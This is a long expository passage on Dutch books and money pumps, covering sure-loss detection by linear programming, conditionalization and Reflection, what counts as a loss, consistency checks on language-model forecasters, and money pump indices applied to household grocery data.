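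This last step is a linear programme, a standard type of problem in which one maximises a quantity under constraints that involve only weighted sums. Let gᵢ(w) be the agent's gain in world w from a unit stake on bet i, and let sᵢ be the stake. The problem is to find the largest t such that

Σ sᵢ gᵢ(w) ≤ −t in every world w, where each sᵢ ≥ 0 and the stakes add up to at most 1.

If t is positive, the stakes form a sure-loss book, and the agent loses at least t in every world. For the race, the best stakes are a third of a unit on each bet, and t is 0.05. If the largest t is zero, no such book exists, and the solution also provides probabilities for the worlds that together fit all the prices.

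If a probability distribution fits a record, the record can't contain a sure-loss book. Under that distribution, each bet has an expected gain of zero or more, so any combination of the bets does too. But a sure-loss book loses in every world, so its expected gain is negative under any distribution.

An agent's prices must either match some probability or allow a sure loss, as a graph of its prices for a rain ticket and a no-rain ticket shows. The tickets are worth (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and every probability of rain gives a point on the straight line between these two. An agent that prices both tickets at 0.60 is at (0.6, 0.6), which is off the line. The direction to that point from the nearest point on the line gives the stakes, which here are equal amounts of both tickets. A trader who sells the agent one of each collects 1.20 and pays out 1 whether or not it rains.

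With more events, each set of prices is a point, and the points that fit some probability distribution form a convex shape with flat sides and a possible world at each corner. Any point in the shape is a weighted average of the corners, where the weights are the probabilities of those worlds. If a set of prices lies outside the shape, a flat surface can always separate it from the shape, and the direction at right angles to that surface gives the stakes for a set of bets that is sure to lose money.

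The list of worlds can become very long. Twenty unrelated events have 2²⁰ combinations of outcomes, or about a million. Checking prices can therefore take far more computation than checking a record of purchases against GARP.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

An agent might buy a ticket for 0.40 but refuse to sell it for less than 0.50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one reason, from a 2007 paper by Darrell Rowbottom: a seller gets the money now and may have to pay out later, which is often better than paying now and perhaps collecting later. The agent may also be unsure of the probability.

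The linear programme still works if the agent treats each buying price as a lower limit on the event's probability and each selling price as an upper limit. In the race, the probability of h must be at least 0.40 and that of k at least 0.35, so the probability of "h or k" must be at least 0.75, which contradicts its upper limit of 0.60. If the agent would pay only 0.30 for h and 0.25 for k, probabilities of 0.32 and 0.26 would satisfy all the limits. A wide gap between buying and selling prices makes a sure loss less likely, but it also makes the record less informative. For example, an agent that buys only at 0 and sells only at 1 will always pass the test.

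The record therefore has to include which side of each bet the agent took. If 0.40, 0.35 and 0.60 are prices at which the agent would either buy or sell, someone could reverse all three bets and give it a certain profit of 0.15, which would be evidence of the same incoherence. But if 0.40 and 0.35 are only selling prices and 0.60 is only a buying price, the agent may just have found a bargain.

### Measuring incoherence

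The size of a sure loss depends on how much the other party bets. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) therefore divides the sure loss by a measure of the size of the bets. It defines the rate of incoherence as the largest value of this ratio over all choices of stakes.

Their example is an agent that will pay 0.60 for a ticket on an event and 0.60 for a ticket on its not happening. A gambler can guarantee a profit as long as neither stake is more than 1.5 times the other, and does best with equal stakes. With one ticket of each kind, the agent loses 0.20. The rate depends on the divisor:

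| Loss of 0.20 divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| The total of the stakes (2) | 0.10 |
| The largest stake (1) | 0.20 |
| The most the agent could lose on each ticket, added up (1.20) | 0.17 |
| The most the gambler could lose on each ticket, added up (0.80) | 0.25 |

*How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) introduced two such indices, one for the bookmaker's rate of loss and one for the gambler's rate of profit.

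The first two rates in the table also measure how much the agent would have to change its prices to make them coherent. It can do this by moving each price by 0.10, to 0.50, for a total change of 0.20. No smaller maximum or total change would be enough. For the race, the smallest maximum change is 0.05 and the smallest total change is 0.15, and prices of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.65 would be coherent. But the agent could also leave two of the prices alone and change the third by 0.15, so the measure doesn't identify which price was the mistake.

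An agent can also reveal incoherent prices without placing any bets. Schervish and colleagues consider a statistician deciding whether an unknown quantity is 0 or 1 from a measurement with random error. However large the error, the statistician uses the best test that wrongly rejects 0 only 5% of the time. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When the error has a standard deviation of 1, this test is optimal for someone who starts out 76% confident that the quantity is 0. When the standard deviation is 2, it is optimal for someone who starts out 67% confident. The instrument's precision is not evidence about the quantity, so the statistician's choices imply two different prices for the same event. The rate of incoherence is up to 8.3%, measured against the most the statistician could lose on each bet.

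### Logical relations between events

The agent at the race is certain to lose only because h and k exclude each other. If the horses could tie, and both tickets paid in full when they did, the list of worlds would need another row. In that row, the agent would collect 2 on the tickets it bought and pay 1 on the ticket it sold, gaining 0.85 after the 0.15 difference in prices. The same three prices would then be coherent. An agent that recorded the prices but not the rule about ties couldn't tell whether the prices guaranteed a loss.

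An agent can detect only the incoherence that follows from logical relations it knows about, and some of these are hard to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who isn't fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they don't know anyone has proved it. Since the theorem is necessarily true, selling a ticket on it for 0.90 guarantees a loss of 0.10. But the seller's list of worlds would include one in which the theorem is false, so the check would not detect the loss.

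### Learning between bets

Prices set at different times can look incoherent because the agent learned something in between. Suppose an agent has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.5 that tomorrow will be cloudy, and buys a ticket for £5 that pays £10 if it isn't cloudy. It then reads a forecast, raises its credence in cloud to 0.9, and buys a ticket for £9 that pays £10 if it is cloudy. It has spent £14 and will collect £10 whatever the weather, so it is certain to lose £4.

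The linear programme would report a sure-loss book if it were applied to both prices together. But the agent's beliefs were coherent both before and after the forecast. The forecast reduced the expected value of the first ticket from £5 to £1, so the agent had an expected loss of £4 before it bought the second. Buying the second ticket at a fair price made that loss certain without increasing it.

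If the forecast had instead lowered the agent's credence in cloud to 0.1, the agent could have bought the second ticket for £1 and guaranteed a profit of £4. Over many forecasts, an agent that learns well and gets the same offers whether its credence rises or falls should find sure gains in its log as well as sure losses. If it finds only losses, its changes of belief may be predictable, or someone who knows more may be choosing when to offer it bets.

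The log should therefore include what the agent knew when it set each price, so that the agent can look for a sure loss only among prices based on the same information. It should also include the evidence itself. Otherwise the agent could explain away any incoherence by claiming to have learned something, just as it could explain away a cycle by claiming that its tastes had changed.

### Prices set in advance

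An agent can check how it learns by recording conditional prices beforehand. With a conditional bet on cloud given a cloudy forecast, the bookmaker cancels and refunds the price if the forecast isn't cloudy. For the prices to be coherent, the conditional price multiplied by the price of a ticket on a cloudy forecast must equal the price of a ticket on both a cloudy forecast and cloud. If the agent then learns that the forecast is cloudy, and nothing else, the rule of conditionalization requires its new price for cloud to equal the earlier conditional price.

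The philosopher David Lewis constructed a sure-loss book against agents that plan to break this rule. Suppose an agent thinks a cloudy forecast is 50% likely and has a conditional price of 0.80 for cloud, but plans to set its price at 0.60 if it hears such a forecast. A bookmaker first sells it three tickets at its own prices:

| Ticket pays out on | Payout | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy forecast and cloud | 1.00 | 0.40 |
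| Forecast not cloudy | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Cloudy forecast | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The agent has paid 0.90. If the forecast isn't cloudy, it collects 0.80 and loses 0.10. If the forecast is cloudy, it collects 0.20 and sells the bookmaker a 1-unit ticket on cloud for 0.60. Any payout on that ticket cancels the payout on the first one, so the agent again loses 0.10.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that this works only if the agent has settled on its plan in advance. An agent that had no plan and ended up at 0.60 has departed from its earlier conditional price, but the bookmaker had no strategy that guaranteed a profit. If the agent recorded its plan, it can compare the planned price of 0.60 with the conditional price of 0.80 and find the conflict before the forecast arrives.

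The argument also assumes that the agent will learn exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive facts. J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that without this assumption, even an agent that follows the rule can be vulnerable to a sure loss. Suppose the agent will learn one of two facts that could both be true, and learning either would raise its credence that both are. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays if both are true from the agent beforehand and sell it back afterwards at a higher price.

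In 1984, van Fraassen proposed a further requirement, called Reflection, that an agent trust its future credences. If it supposes that its future credence in a claim will be r, its present credence in that claim, given that supposition, should also be r. A bookmaker can also construct a sure-loss strategy against an agent that violates Reflection, but many philosophers think violating it is sometimes right.

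David Christensen's 1991 paper "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" gives one counterexample. Someone has taken a drug that will convince them in an hour that they can fly, without otherwise affecting their reasoning. They shouldn't think now that they will be able to fly just because they are going to believe it. Suppose they now sell a ticket that pays £1 if they can fly in an hour's time. They sell it for 1p and buy it back for 99p once the drug has taken effect. They lose 98p, and a bookmaker who knew about the drug could have planned both trades in advance.

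Christensen replies that bets made at different times don't reveal the kind of inconsistency that simultaneous prices do. Two people who disagreed about the weather could also lose £4 between them on the cloud tickets without either being inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this reply would also excuse the agent in Lewis's example, whose plan seems to conflict with its present conditional price.

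In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock suggested looking at what the bookmaker has to know. In another counterexample to Reflection, by William Talbott, someone is 99% sure they ate spaghetti last night but expects that in a year they will have forgotten and will put the probability at 10%. A bookmaker may need information that the forgetful person lacks to exploit this, but needs no such information to exploit the person who took the drug, who remembers everything. An agent in that position needs to record in its log which prices it set under the drug's influence, because the prices alone look the same as those of someone who made a mistake.

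### Whether the values of bets add up

Frederic Schick argued in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986) that an agent can value a pair of bets at less than the sum of their separate values. In the race, the agent might value a ticket on h alone at 0.40 and a ticket on k alone at 0.35, but the two together at only 0.60. It would then value the pair the same as a ticket on "h or k", without contradiction, and would refuse to buy both tickets at their separate prices. Schick raised a similar objection to money pumps, where an agent can look back at its earlier trades.

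*Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt, 1993) illustrates the objection with someone who has $2, needs $1 for the bus, and would rather take a $6 taxi. They would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, and they would accept the same bet on a five. But they wouldn't accept both bets, because losing both would mean walking home.

Armendt first replies that a sure-loss book only vividly illustrates an agent giving the same thing two values at once, which he calls "divided-mind inconsistency". It therefore doesn't matter that real bookmakers are rarely so cunning, or that the agent could refuse to bet. But Schick's objection remains, because someone can value a bundle differently from the sum of its parts without giving the same thing two values.

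Armendt then observes that dollars don't capture everything at stake in the bus example, and proposes measuring the payoffs in units of value instead. An agent might still give extra weight to the risk of losing both bets. But Armendt argues that it should then also give extra weight to a single bet with a doubled stake, so its price per unit would depend on the size of the bet. The Dutch book argument already relies on the assumption that this price is fixed, because the strength of a belief shouldn't depend on the stakes. In his view, someone who rejects additivity for this reason is rejecting that earlier assumption.

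Armendt admits that this doesn't cover agents that value a combination at more than the sum of its parts, such as someone who would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together provide the same coverage. He thinks such cases are less common and would have to be widespread to undermine the argument.

An agent can use Armendt's point to check its own prices. If it would pay 0.40 for a 1-unit ticket on h but only 0.70 for a 2-unit ticket, it shouldn't assume that its prices for separate tickets add up. It could repeat the check with smaller stakes, though the philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that people may not bother with trifling bets. The log should distinguish completed trades from quoted prices and list the bets the agent already held when it made each trade or quote. If the agent at the race made all three trades, it loses 0.15 however it values combinations.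 If it only quoted the prices, it might have refused the second ticket after buying the first.

### Checks on language-model forecasters

Researchers now look for sure-loss books in the forecasts of language models. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten checks based on logical relations between questions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, the probabilities that something happens and that it doesn't should add up to 1. They asked a model each question separately and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee from its answers.

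In the calculation, traders deal with an imaginary market maker whose starting prices are the model's forecasts. A trader who changes a probability from p to q earns log q − log p if the event happens and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Under this rule, an inconsistency of a given size yields more profit when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite add up to 110%, and forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so both pairs are off by ten points. But the second pair gives the trader more than five times as much guaranteed profit, because it implies chances of both 11% and 1% for the same outcome.

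A model may answer 48% on one run and 50% on the next, so Paleka and colleagues allow for some noise. They count a violation only if it is at least about as large as the one in the pair of 50% and 60%. The table gives some results for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, on questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. The last column gives the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. That correlation excludes forecasters that did worse than random guessing.

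| Check | Violations by o1-mini (markets / news) | Correlation with error (markets / news) |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer the same | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| If one event implies another, it is no more likely | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| Conditional probabilities fit the others | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

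The conditional check correlated most strongly with accuracy, and the researchers could run it before anyone knew the outcomes. Part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. The sample of forecasters was also small, and all used models from 2024.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair incoherent forecasts. Their system asked GPT-4o mini related questions and replaced its answers with the coherent ones a trader would have bet on. The forecasts improved on the checks used for the repair, but they didn't reliably improve on the other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass several of the checks, including the first two in the table. An agent may therefore still have poor beliefs after removing a sure loss from its record.

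*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses linear programmes to find the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar asked language models about events generated from stock-market returns and found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had richer logical relationships. Adding irrelevant details to the context could increase the incoherence tenfold. An agent that tests its own prices should therefore vary the irrelevant details as well as the questions, and log the exact wording each time.

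## What counts as a loss

An agent that has accepted a sure-loss book can easily recognise its loss, because it bet to win money and is certain to end up with less. The job candidate's case is harder, because the candidate paid $60 over three trades and got the original contract back, but preferred the result of each trade to what they gave up for it. To call this a loss, they need a standard by which the trades together can leave someone worse off even if each one was an improvement.

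### Comparing the end with the beginning

The usual standard compares what the agent ended up with to what it would have had if it had refused every offer. For the candidate, the argument has three premises:

1. The candidate has ended up with A⁻, which is contract A and $60 less.
2. The candidate prefers A to A⁻.
3. The candidate could have had A by refusing to trade.

The log of trades and payments establishes premise 1. Premise 2 has to come from what the candidate knows about their own wants, since the dean never offered them that choice. Premise 3 is about what would have happened if the candidate had refused, and it can be false even when the others are true. A homeowner who buys fire insurance ends the year with the same house and less money, but without paying they would have had an uninsured house. Similarly, if the dean would have withdrawn contract A from a candidate who didn't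 bribe him, the $60 kept that contract available. An agent should therefore log what it thought would happen if it refused.

Gustafsson uses the same comparison in his Principle of Unexploitability. Under this principle, a rational agent that knows the whole set-up won't follow a plan that ends in A⁻ if it could have had A by refusing all the exploiter's offers. The agent's knowledge affects whether it was irrational, but not whether it lost anything, so a candidate who didn't know a third offer was coming is still $60 poorer.

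The candidate might object that this standard relies only on the preference for A over A⁻, and not on the three preferences behind the trades. Any three of these four preferences conflict with the fourth, so the loop doesn't show which one to give up. But each of the three behind the trades involves a trade-off between rank and money that the candidate could reasonably have made differently. A and A⁻ differ only in money, so preferring A involves no trade-off, and the candidate can give up that preference only by deciding that they don't want the $60.

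Nor can the candidate argue that three improvements must add up to an overall improvement. That inference assumes transitivity, which their preferences violate.

The candidate finds the loss only by comparing the last entry in the log with the holdings before the first, because no single entry shows it. At the third offer, for example, the candidate could no longer keep A for free and had to choose between B − $40 and A − $60. Gustafsson points out that it can be rational to pay for something you can no longer have for free.

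### Losses and missed gains

One could instead compare the outcome with the best the agent could have had. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) discusses an earlier argument by Gustafsson that makes this comparison without any trades. Whichever of the three contracts the candidate picks, they prefer another. By that standard, an agent with cyclic preferences would lose every time it chose from the full set, even if it never paid anyone.

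Levy objects that this uses preferences between pairs of options to judge a choice among three. Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, and mountaineering over staying at home, but he might happily choose Rome when all three are available. His preferences between pairs don't determine what he prefers among all three, so he may have no reason to think he chose badly.

Missed gains are also a poor sign of a fault in the agent's preferences. Gustafsson imagines an endless series of offers, each adding more money to A. The agent can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it accepts every offer, it has to return everything and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, it could have had more by accepting one more offer, so even an agent with flawless preferences would miss a sure gain. But it would not have to pay for something it could have kept for free, which is why Gustafsson counts only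 that kind of payment as exploitation.

### What a currency has to be like

A currency here is any resource that an agent gives up in trades and uses to count its losses. Money-pump arguments need the agent to be willing to give up some of it for each preferred option, or at least for one. Gustafsson secures this by assuming that if the agent prefers one option to another, it also prefers some souring of the first option (a worse version of it) to the second. He calls this assumption Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. The idea is that the agent prefers the first option by some margin, so it should be willing to give up something smaller than that margin to get it.

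An agent might prefer A to B by less than the smallest coin is worth. Gustafsson's solution is to let it accept a risk of losing money instead of paying a set amount. If it wouldn't pay a cent to swap B for A, it might accept a 10% chance of losing a cent. An agent that took this risk once per lap would have about a 35% chance of completing ten laps without losing anything, so its log should include the risks it accepted as well as the money it lost.

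An agent reading its own log doesn't need the principle to know that it was willing to pay, because it has already paid. It needs to know whether the payments left it worse off. They did if the currency meets four conditions:

- *More of it is always better.* For any item, the agent prefers having the item and more of the currency to having the item and less. This gives premise 2.
- *Its value doesn't depend on the item held.* The agent can then add up payments it made while holding different contracts.
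- *Its value is stable throughout the record.* Otherwise, equal payments on different days could have different costs.
- *The agent received nothing else of value in return.* A⁻ is a souring of A only if the two are otherwise the same.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose the candidate pays in parking permits that only assistant professors can use. The permits are worthless to the candidate once they have the full professorship again, so giving them up is no loss. If only full professors could use the permits, the candidate might give them up gladly while holding contract C and miss them later. To judge a completed loop, the agent only needs to know what the currency is worth to someone holding the final item. The full condition also lets the agent judge payments before the loop closes and predict how much it would lose in another lap.

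The loss can't be measured in the options that make up the cycle, because a 1% chance of having to take B instead is a loss to an agent that holds A but a gain to one that holds C.

Money plays two roles in the professorship example, since it is the bribe and also part of each contract. If the candidate tracked only their money for the first year, the balance would look like this:

| After trade | Contract | Salary compared with A | Bribes so far | Balance |
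|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | +$1,000 | −$20 | +$980 |
| 2 | B | +$500 | −$40 | +$460 |
| 3 | A | $0 | −$60 | −$60 |

The balance falls by $520 at both the second and third trades, but $500 of each fall pays for a higher rank, which the candidate wanted. Over the whole loop, the changes in salary cancel out and only the bribes remain. So the candidate can't treat a fall in the balance as evidence of a loss until they have the same contract again or know what each rank is worth to them.

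### Hard cases

An agent that enjoys trading meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. To check whether enjoyment explains its payments, an agent can imagine being offered the whole loop as a package. For $60, it would swap contract A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up with A again. An agent that enjoys the swaps enough will accept, while the original candidate, who wanted a better contract each time, will refuse.

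The package also suits an agent that wants to hold each item in turn. A person who pays $20 a month to swap one painting for another, and gets the first one back after three months, has rented two paintings and would probably have agreed to this in advance. The candidate held contracts C and B for only a few minutes each, too short a time to use them. A log with the time of each trade would distinguish the two cases.

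This check can fail if surprise is part of the pleasure, as on a mystery tour. Someone might refuse a package that lists every step but still think the trip was worth the money. They could instead compare the price with what they usually pay for similar surprises.

A currency whose value changes during the day causes a different problem. Suppose an agent sells ten minutes of its time for $1 in the morning and buys ten minutes back for $2 at night, ending with as many minutes as before and $1 less. If the minutes are interchangeable, as with processor time for a job due at midnight, the agent has lost a dollar. But a parent who gives up ten minutes in the morning to have ten more at a child's bedtime may think the evening minutes are worth the extra dollar. For the parent, time fails the third condition, so the log should list morning and evening minutes as separate items and use money as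 the currency.

The parent could also have asked in the morning whether they would give up $1 and ten minutes right then for ten minutes at bedtime. If they would have refused in the morning but paid at night, they may have learned something or changed their mind during the day.

Some agents may have no currency. An agent that cares only about which contract it holds, and can swap for free, can go round the loop forever without losing anything, so its record contains a cycle but no money pump.

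More money doesn't necessarily make this agent better off. Suppose it holds contract A, has no use for money except to pay the dean, and always accepts his next offer. With $20, it ends up with contract C. With $40, it ends up with B. With $60, it goes all the way round the loop and ends up with A and no money, as if it had started with nothing. Spending the $60 is a loss only if the agent wants money for something outside the loop.

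Probably few agents lack a resource in which their losses can be measured. Omohundro argues that having more space, time, free energy and matter helps with almost any goal. A system that doesn't fully know its own preferences could start by measuring its losses in these resources. In his example, a driver who keeps circling San Francisco Bay uses up time and free energy.

A hiker on a circular walk uses up time and energy and ends up where they started, but they care about the whole afternoon, not just where it ends, and they get a walk in return. If someone showed them the full route in advance, they would still want to go. A driver who only wants to be in the next city would not, because the route ends where it began.

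An agent could also care about its history because it hates being money-pumped. At the dean's third offer, it might prefer keeping B to having A⁻ and having been pumped. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. The chance to keep A for free is gone by then, and he regards it as a sunk cost. More importantly for judging the loss, this preference has the opposite effect from the hiker's, since someone who hates having been pumped has something to regret in addition to losing $60.

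### Relabelling a loss

Sceptics can take the hiker's case further, because any agent can relabel a leak of resources as spending. The candidate could decide that going round the loop is itself worth $60. If they really value it that much, they haven't lost anything.

But if the candidate starts to enjoy the loop only after discovering it, they still lost $60 by the preferences they had when they paid. Similarly, Gustafsson argues that if an agent has to revise its preferences to escape a pump, this suggests that something was wrong with the old ones.

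A sincere relabelling also has consequences that the candidate can check. Someone who values the loop should be willing to buy it from another dean, prefer paying $30 for it to paying $60, and stop when the price exceeds what the loop is worth to them. If the candidate says they enjoy parting with money, more money isn't always better for them, and they should count their losses in something else.

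Like Armendt, David Lewis thought that being vulnerable to a sure-loss book matters because it shows inconsistency, not because one might meet a cunning bookmaker. In a passage that Levy quotes, Lewis says that someone vulnerable to such a book has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". Levy thinks the same is true of money pumps, where being exploitable is a symptom of the defect and not the defect itself.

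If the candidate accepts three trades at $20 each but refuses the same three as a package for $60, they have made contradictory judgements about the same transaction. They can recognise this without deciding which judgement is right. If they also accept the package, the relabelling is at least consistent.

### Agents with cycles that never pay

Other sceptics deny that inconsistent agents must lose anything. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They show that behaviour can meet both while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They need two further conditions to derive choices that fit an ordering.

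Gustafsson links their work to a strategy called self-regulation. An agent that follows it avoids, where possible, any choice that could lead to an outcome it wouldn't have picked from all those available at the start. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent wouldn't pick A⁻ from the full set, because A is better and also beats everything that A⁻ beats. It therefore refuses the first offer, which is A⁻, and pays nothing.

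In reply, Gustafsson designs a pump that catches self-regulating agents too. The agent starts with a lottery ticket that has an equal chance of becoming A, B or C. It can pay a cent at once to end the dealing. If it refuses, the dealer waits for the draw and then offers a swap for two cents:

| | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | A | B | C |
| Pays at once | A − 1¢ | B − 1¢ | C − 1¢ |
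| Waits and swaps | C − 2¢ | A − 2¢ | B − 2¢ |

The agent prefers C to A, A to B and B to C, all by more than two cents, so it would accept the swap after any draw. Waiting would give it an equal chance of A, B or C and cost two cents. Paying at once gives it the same chances for one cent, so it pays. Self-regulation can't help, because the agent prefers the original ticket to either outcome it can now reach.

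Whether the agent loses in this example also depends on the standard of comparison. The agent prefers the bottom row to the top one in every column, so waiting and swapping looks like a gain whatever the draw. But both rows offer the same three contracts with the same probabilities, and the bottom row comes with two cents less. The swap is therefore a clear loss in money, though the agent's preferences between the contracts can't settle whether it is a loss.

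The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that there are no "coherence theorems", which would state that agents must maximise expected utility or be liable to follow a strategy that is worse than another available one. He suggests that some agents who don't maximise expected utility can protect themselves by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. He had in mind agents with gaps in their preferences, who for some pairs of options neither prefer one nor are indifferent between them. These agents can follow the rule without ever choosing an option they like less than another one on offer.

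The rule would also save the job candidate money, but it would make them choose against their own preference. The candidate pays $20 to swap A for C. When the dean then offers B, the candidate refuses because they remember turning down A, which they prefer to B. They keep C, although they prefer B to C. Gustafsson considers this irrational, and thinks that an option which is no longer available gives no reason to refuse another. An agent that mainly wants to keep its money may not mind choosing against its preference.

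Even so, an agent that follows the rule can detect the cycle if it logs its reasons. In the entry for the refusal, the candidate would record that they wanted B more than C but turned B down because they had given up A, which they liked more than B. Together with the earlier swap of A for C, this entry shows the whole cycle. By then the candidate has paid only $20, for a contract they still prefer to the one they gave up.

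### Counting several resources at once

An agent that cares about money, time and energy may not know the exchange rates between them, but it can still recognise some losses. If it has the same item as before but less of at least one resource and no more of any other, it is worse off whatever the rates are.

Requiring a loss in every resource would be too strict, since a candidate who lost $60 but no time or energy would pass as unharmed. Even the weaker test misses losses in which the agent gained a little of something. It can find more of them by adding loops together:

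| | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's loop | −$2 | +10 minutes |
| Tuesday's loop | +$1 | −10 minutes |
| Both | −$1 | 0 |

Monday's loop was worthwhile only if ten minutes are worth at least $2, and Tuesday's only if they are worth at most $1. Either could be justified alone, but no fixed exchange rate between time and money justifies both. The prices are the same as in the sale of ten minutes, so the agent again has to be sure that Monday's minutes and Tuesday's are interchangeable.

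The same reasoning works for any number of loops and resources. Let dₖⱼ be the change in resource j after loop k. Either there are positive weights wⱼ such that

Σⱼ wⱼ dₖⱼ ≥ 0 for every loop k,

or some combination of the loops, with repeats allowed, leaves the agent with less of one resource and no more of any other. An agent can check which is true with a linear programme, as it would check betting prices for a sure loss. If suitable weights exist, they are exchange rates at which none of its loops was a loss. They may be absurd, such as $1,000 for a minute, so the agent still has to ask whether it accepts them.

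A rough idea of the rate often helps. If the agent knows only that an hour is worth between $5 and $50, a loop that costs $60 and saves an hour is a loss at every rate in that range.

This method doesn't require a single currency, but the other conditions still apply. More of each resource must be better, each must keep its value, and the list must include everything the agent gained. For example, the candidate also learned that the dean takes bribes. If they would have paid $60 to find that out, the afternoon wasn't a loss.

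## Measuring the loss in money

A record of purchases either satisfies GARP or violates it, and one careless purchase can be enough to violate it. An agent that finds a violation can work out how much it matters from the prices in the same record. For example, the shopper who bought rice and beans could have saved $2.

### Two indices

Sydney Afriat, whose theorem links GARP to utility functions, also proposed an efficiency index. To calculate it, one reduces the shopper's budget on each occasion to a fraction e of what they spent, and removes the arrows to bundles they could no longer afford. The index is the highest e below which the remaining arrows satisfy GARP. The rice and beans shopper spent $5 each day when the other bundle cost $4, so the loop remains until e falls to 0.8, which is the shopper's index.

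The index can be read as a margin of error. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* that an index of 0.95 means some utility function ranks each purchase above everything that was more than 5% cheaper.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed a different measure. Their money pump index is the profit a trader could make from a loop, divided by what the shopper spent on the purchases in it. For a loop of n purchases,

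MPI = Σ pᵢ·(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) / Σ pᵢ·xᵢ, where xₙ₊₁ is x₁.

For rice and beans this is $2 out of $10, or 20%, which matches the efficiency index of 0.8. The two measures can differ when the steps of a loop are unequal. Suppose two shoppers each spend $10 a day for two days. On each day, the first shopper could have bought the other day's bundle for $9. The second could have bought it for $9 on one day and $2 on the other. Both have an efficiency index of 0.9, because a 10% cut in the budget is enough to remove an arrow and break the loop. But a trader could make $2 from the first shopper and $9 from the second, so their money pump indices are 10% and 45%.

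Echenique and colleagues construct an extreme case with three purchases. In one version, the shopper spends 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. On the first two occasions, the next bundle in the loop would have cost exactly the same as the one the shopper bought. On the third, it would have cost one cent. The efficiency index is a perfect 1, since the slightest cut in the budget breaks the loop, and a tiny misjudgement could explain the record. Yet the trader makes 99 cents on sales of $1.20.

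### Groceries in the Midwest

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped the food purchases by brand and by four-week period, partly so that stocking up during a sale wouldn't look like a change in consumption. This gave 26 observations for each household.

Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP. The average money pump index was about 6% of spending within a loop, or $12.80 a month for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. A loop of two months would have cost about $26, compared with about $5,500 spent on food over the two years. The median household with violations had only three loops of up to four purchases.

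All but one of the 396 households had at least one pair of purchases that directly contradicted each other, so an agent in this dataset that compared its purchases only in pairs would almost always have learned that it had violated GARP. However, Aguiar and colleagues found pairwise contradictions uncommon elsewhere.

A small loss doesn't necessarily show consistency, because the prices may have given the shopper little opportunity to lose money. Dean and Martin studied 977 households in the Denver area over two years. They weighted each arrow by the difference in cost between the bundle the household bought and the one it passed up, then found the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose removal would break every loop. That total averaged 0.16% of a household's spending. Simulated households that chose at random from the same budgets averaged 0.45%, so the real ones were only moderately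 more consistent.

In the Midwestern data, 396 of the 494 households violated GARP, but only three or four would have done so if they had divided their budgets at random. As in Crawford and Tian's simulations, random choices among so many goods rarely conflict, while real households buy a few favourites. Echenique and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust random choice as a benchmark for irrationality.

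They also checked only loops of up to four purchases, because twenty-six purchases can form about 4 × 10²⁵ loops. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013), in a comment also titled *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, showed that the mean and median across all loops are hard to compute, and proposed using the maximum and minimum, which are easy to compute. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimated the mean by putting the purchases in random orders and sampling loops from each order. For the 396 households, this gave an average of 6.07%, compared with 6.10% from the short loops alone, so leaving out the longer loops had made little difference.

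### Could errors in the prices explain the loss?

The grocery data contained shelf prices, but some customers paid less because they had coupons. Echenique and colleagues therefore turned their index into a statistical test of whether such errors in the recorded prices could account for the losses.

Suppose a shopper chose rationally at the true prices, and an extra dollar was worth the same to them on both occasions. Then swapping the two purchases couldn't have saved money at the true prices, and any saving that appears in the record must come from errors in the recorded ones. If those errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their contribution to the apparent saving has a standard deviation of

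√2 × σ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the distance between the two bundles (the square root of the summed squares of the differences in quantity). A saving of more than 1.645 times this amount would arise from errors less than 5% of the time.

The rice and beans bundles differ by one kilo of each good, so the distance is √2 and the standard deviation is 2σ. The $2 loss is therefore statistically significant if σ is below about 61 cents a kilo. With true prices of $1 and $2, errors larger than that would mean very poor record-keeping.

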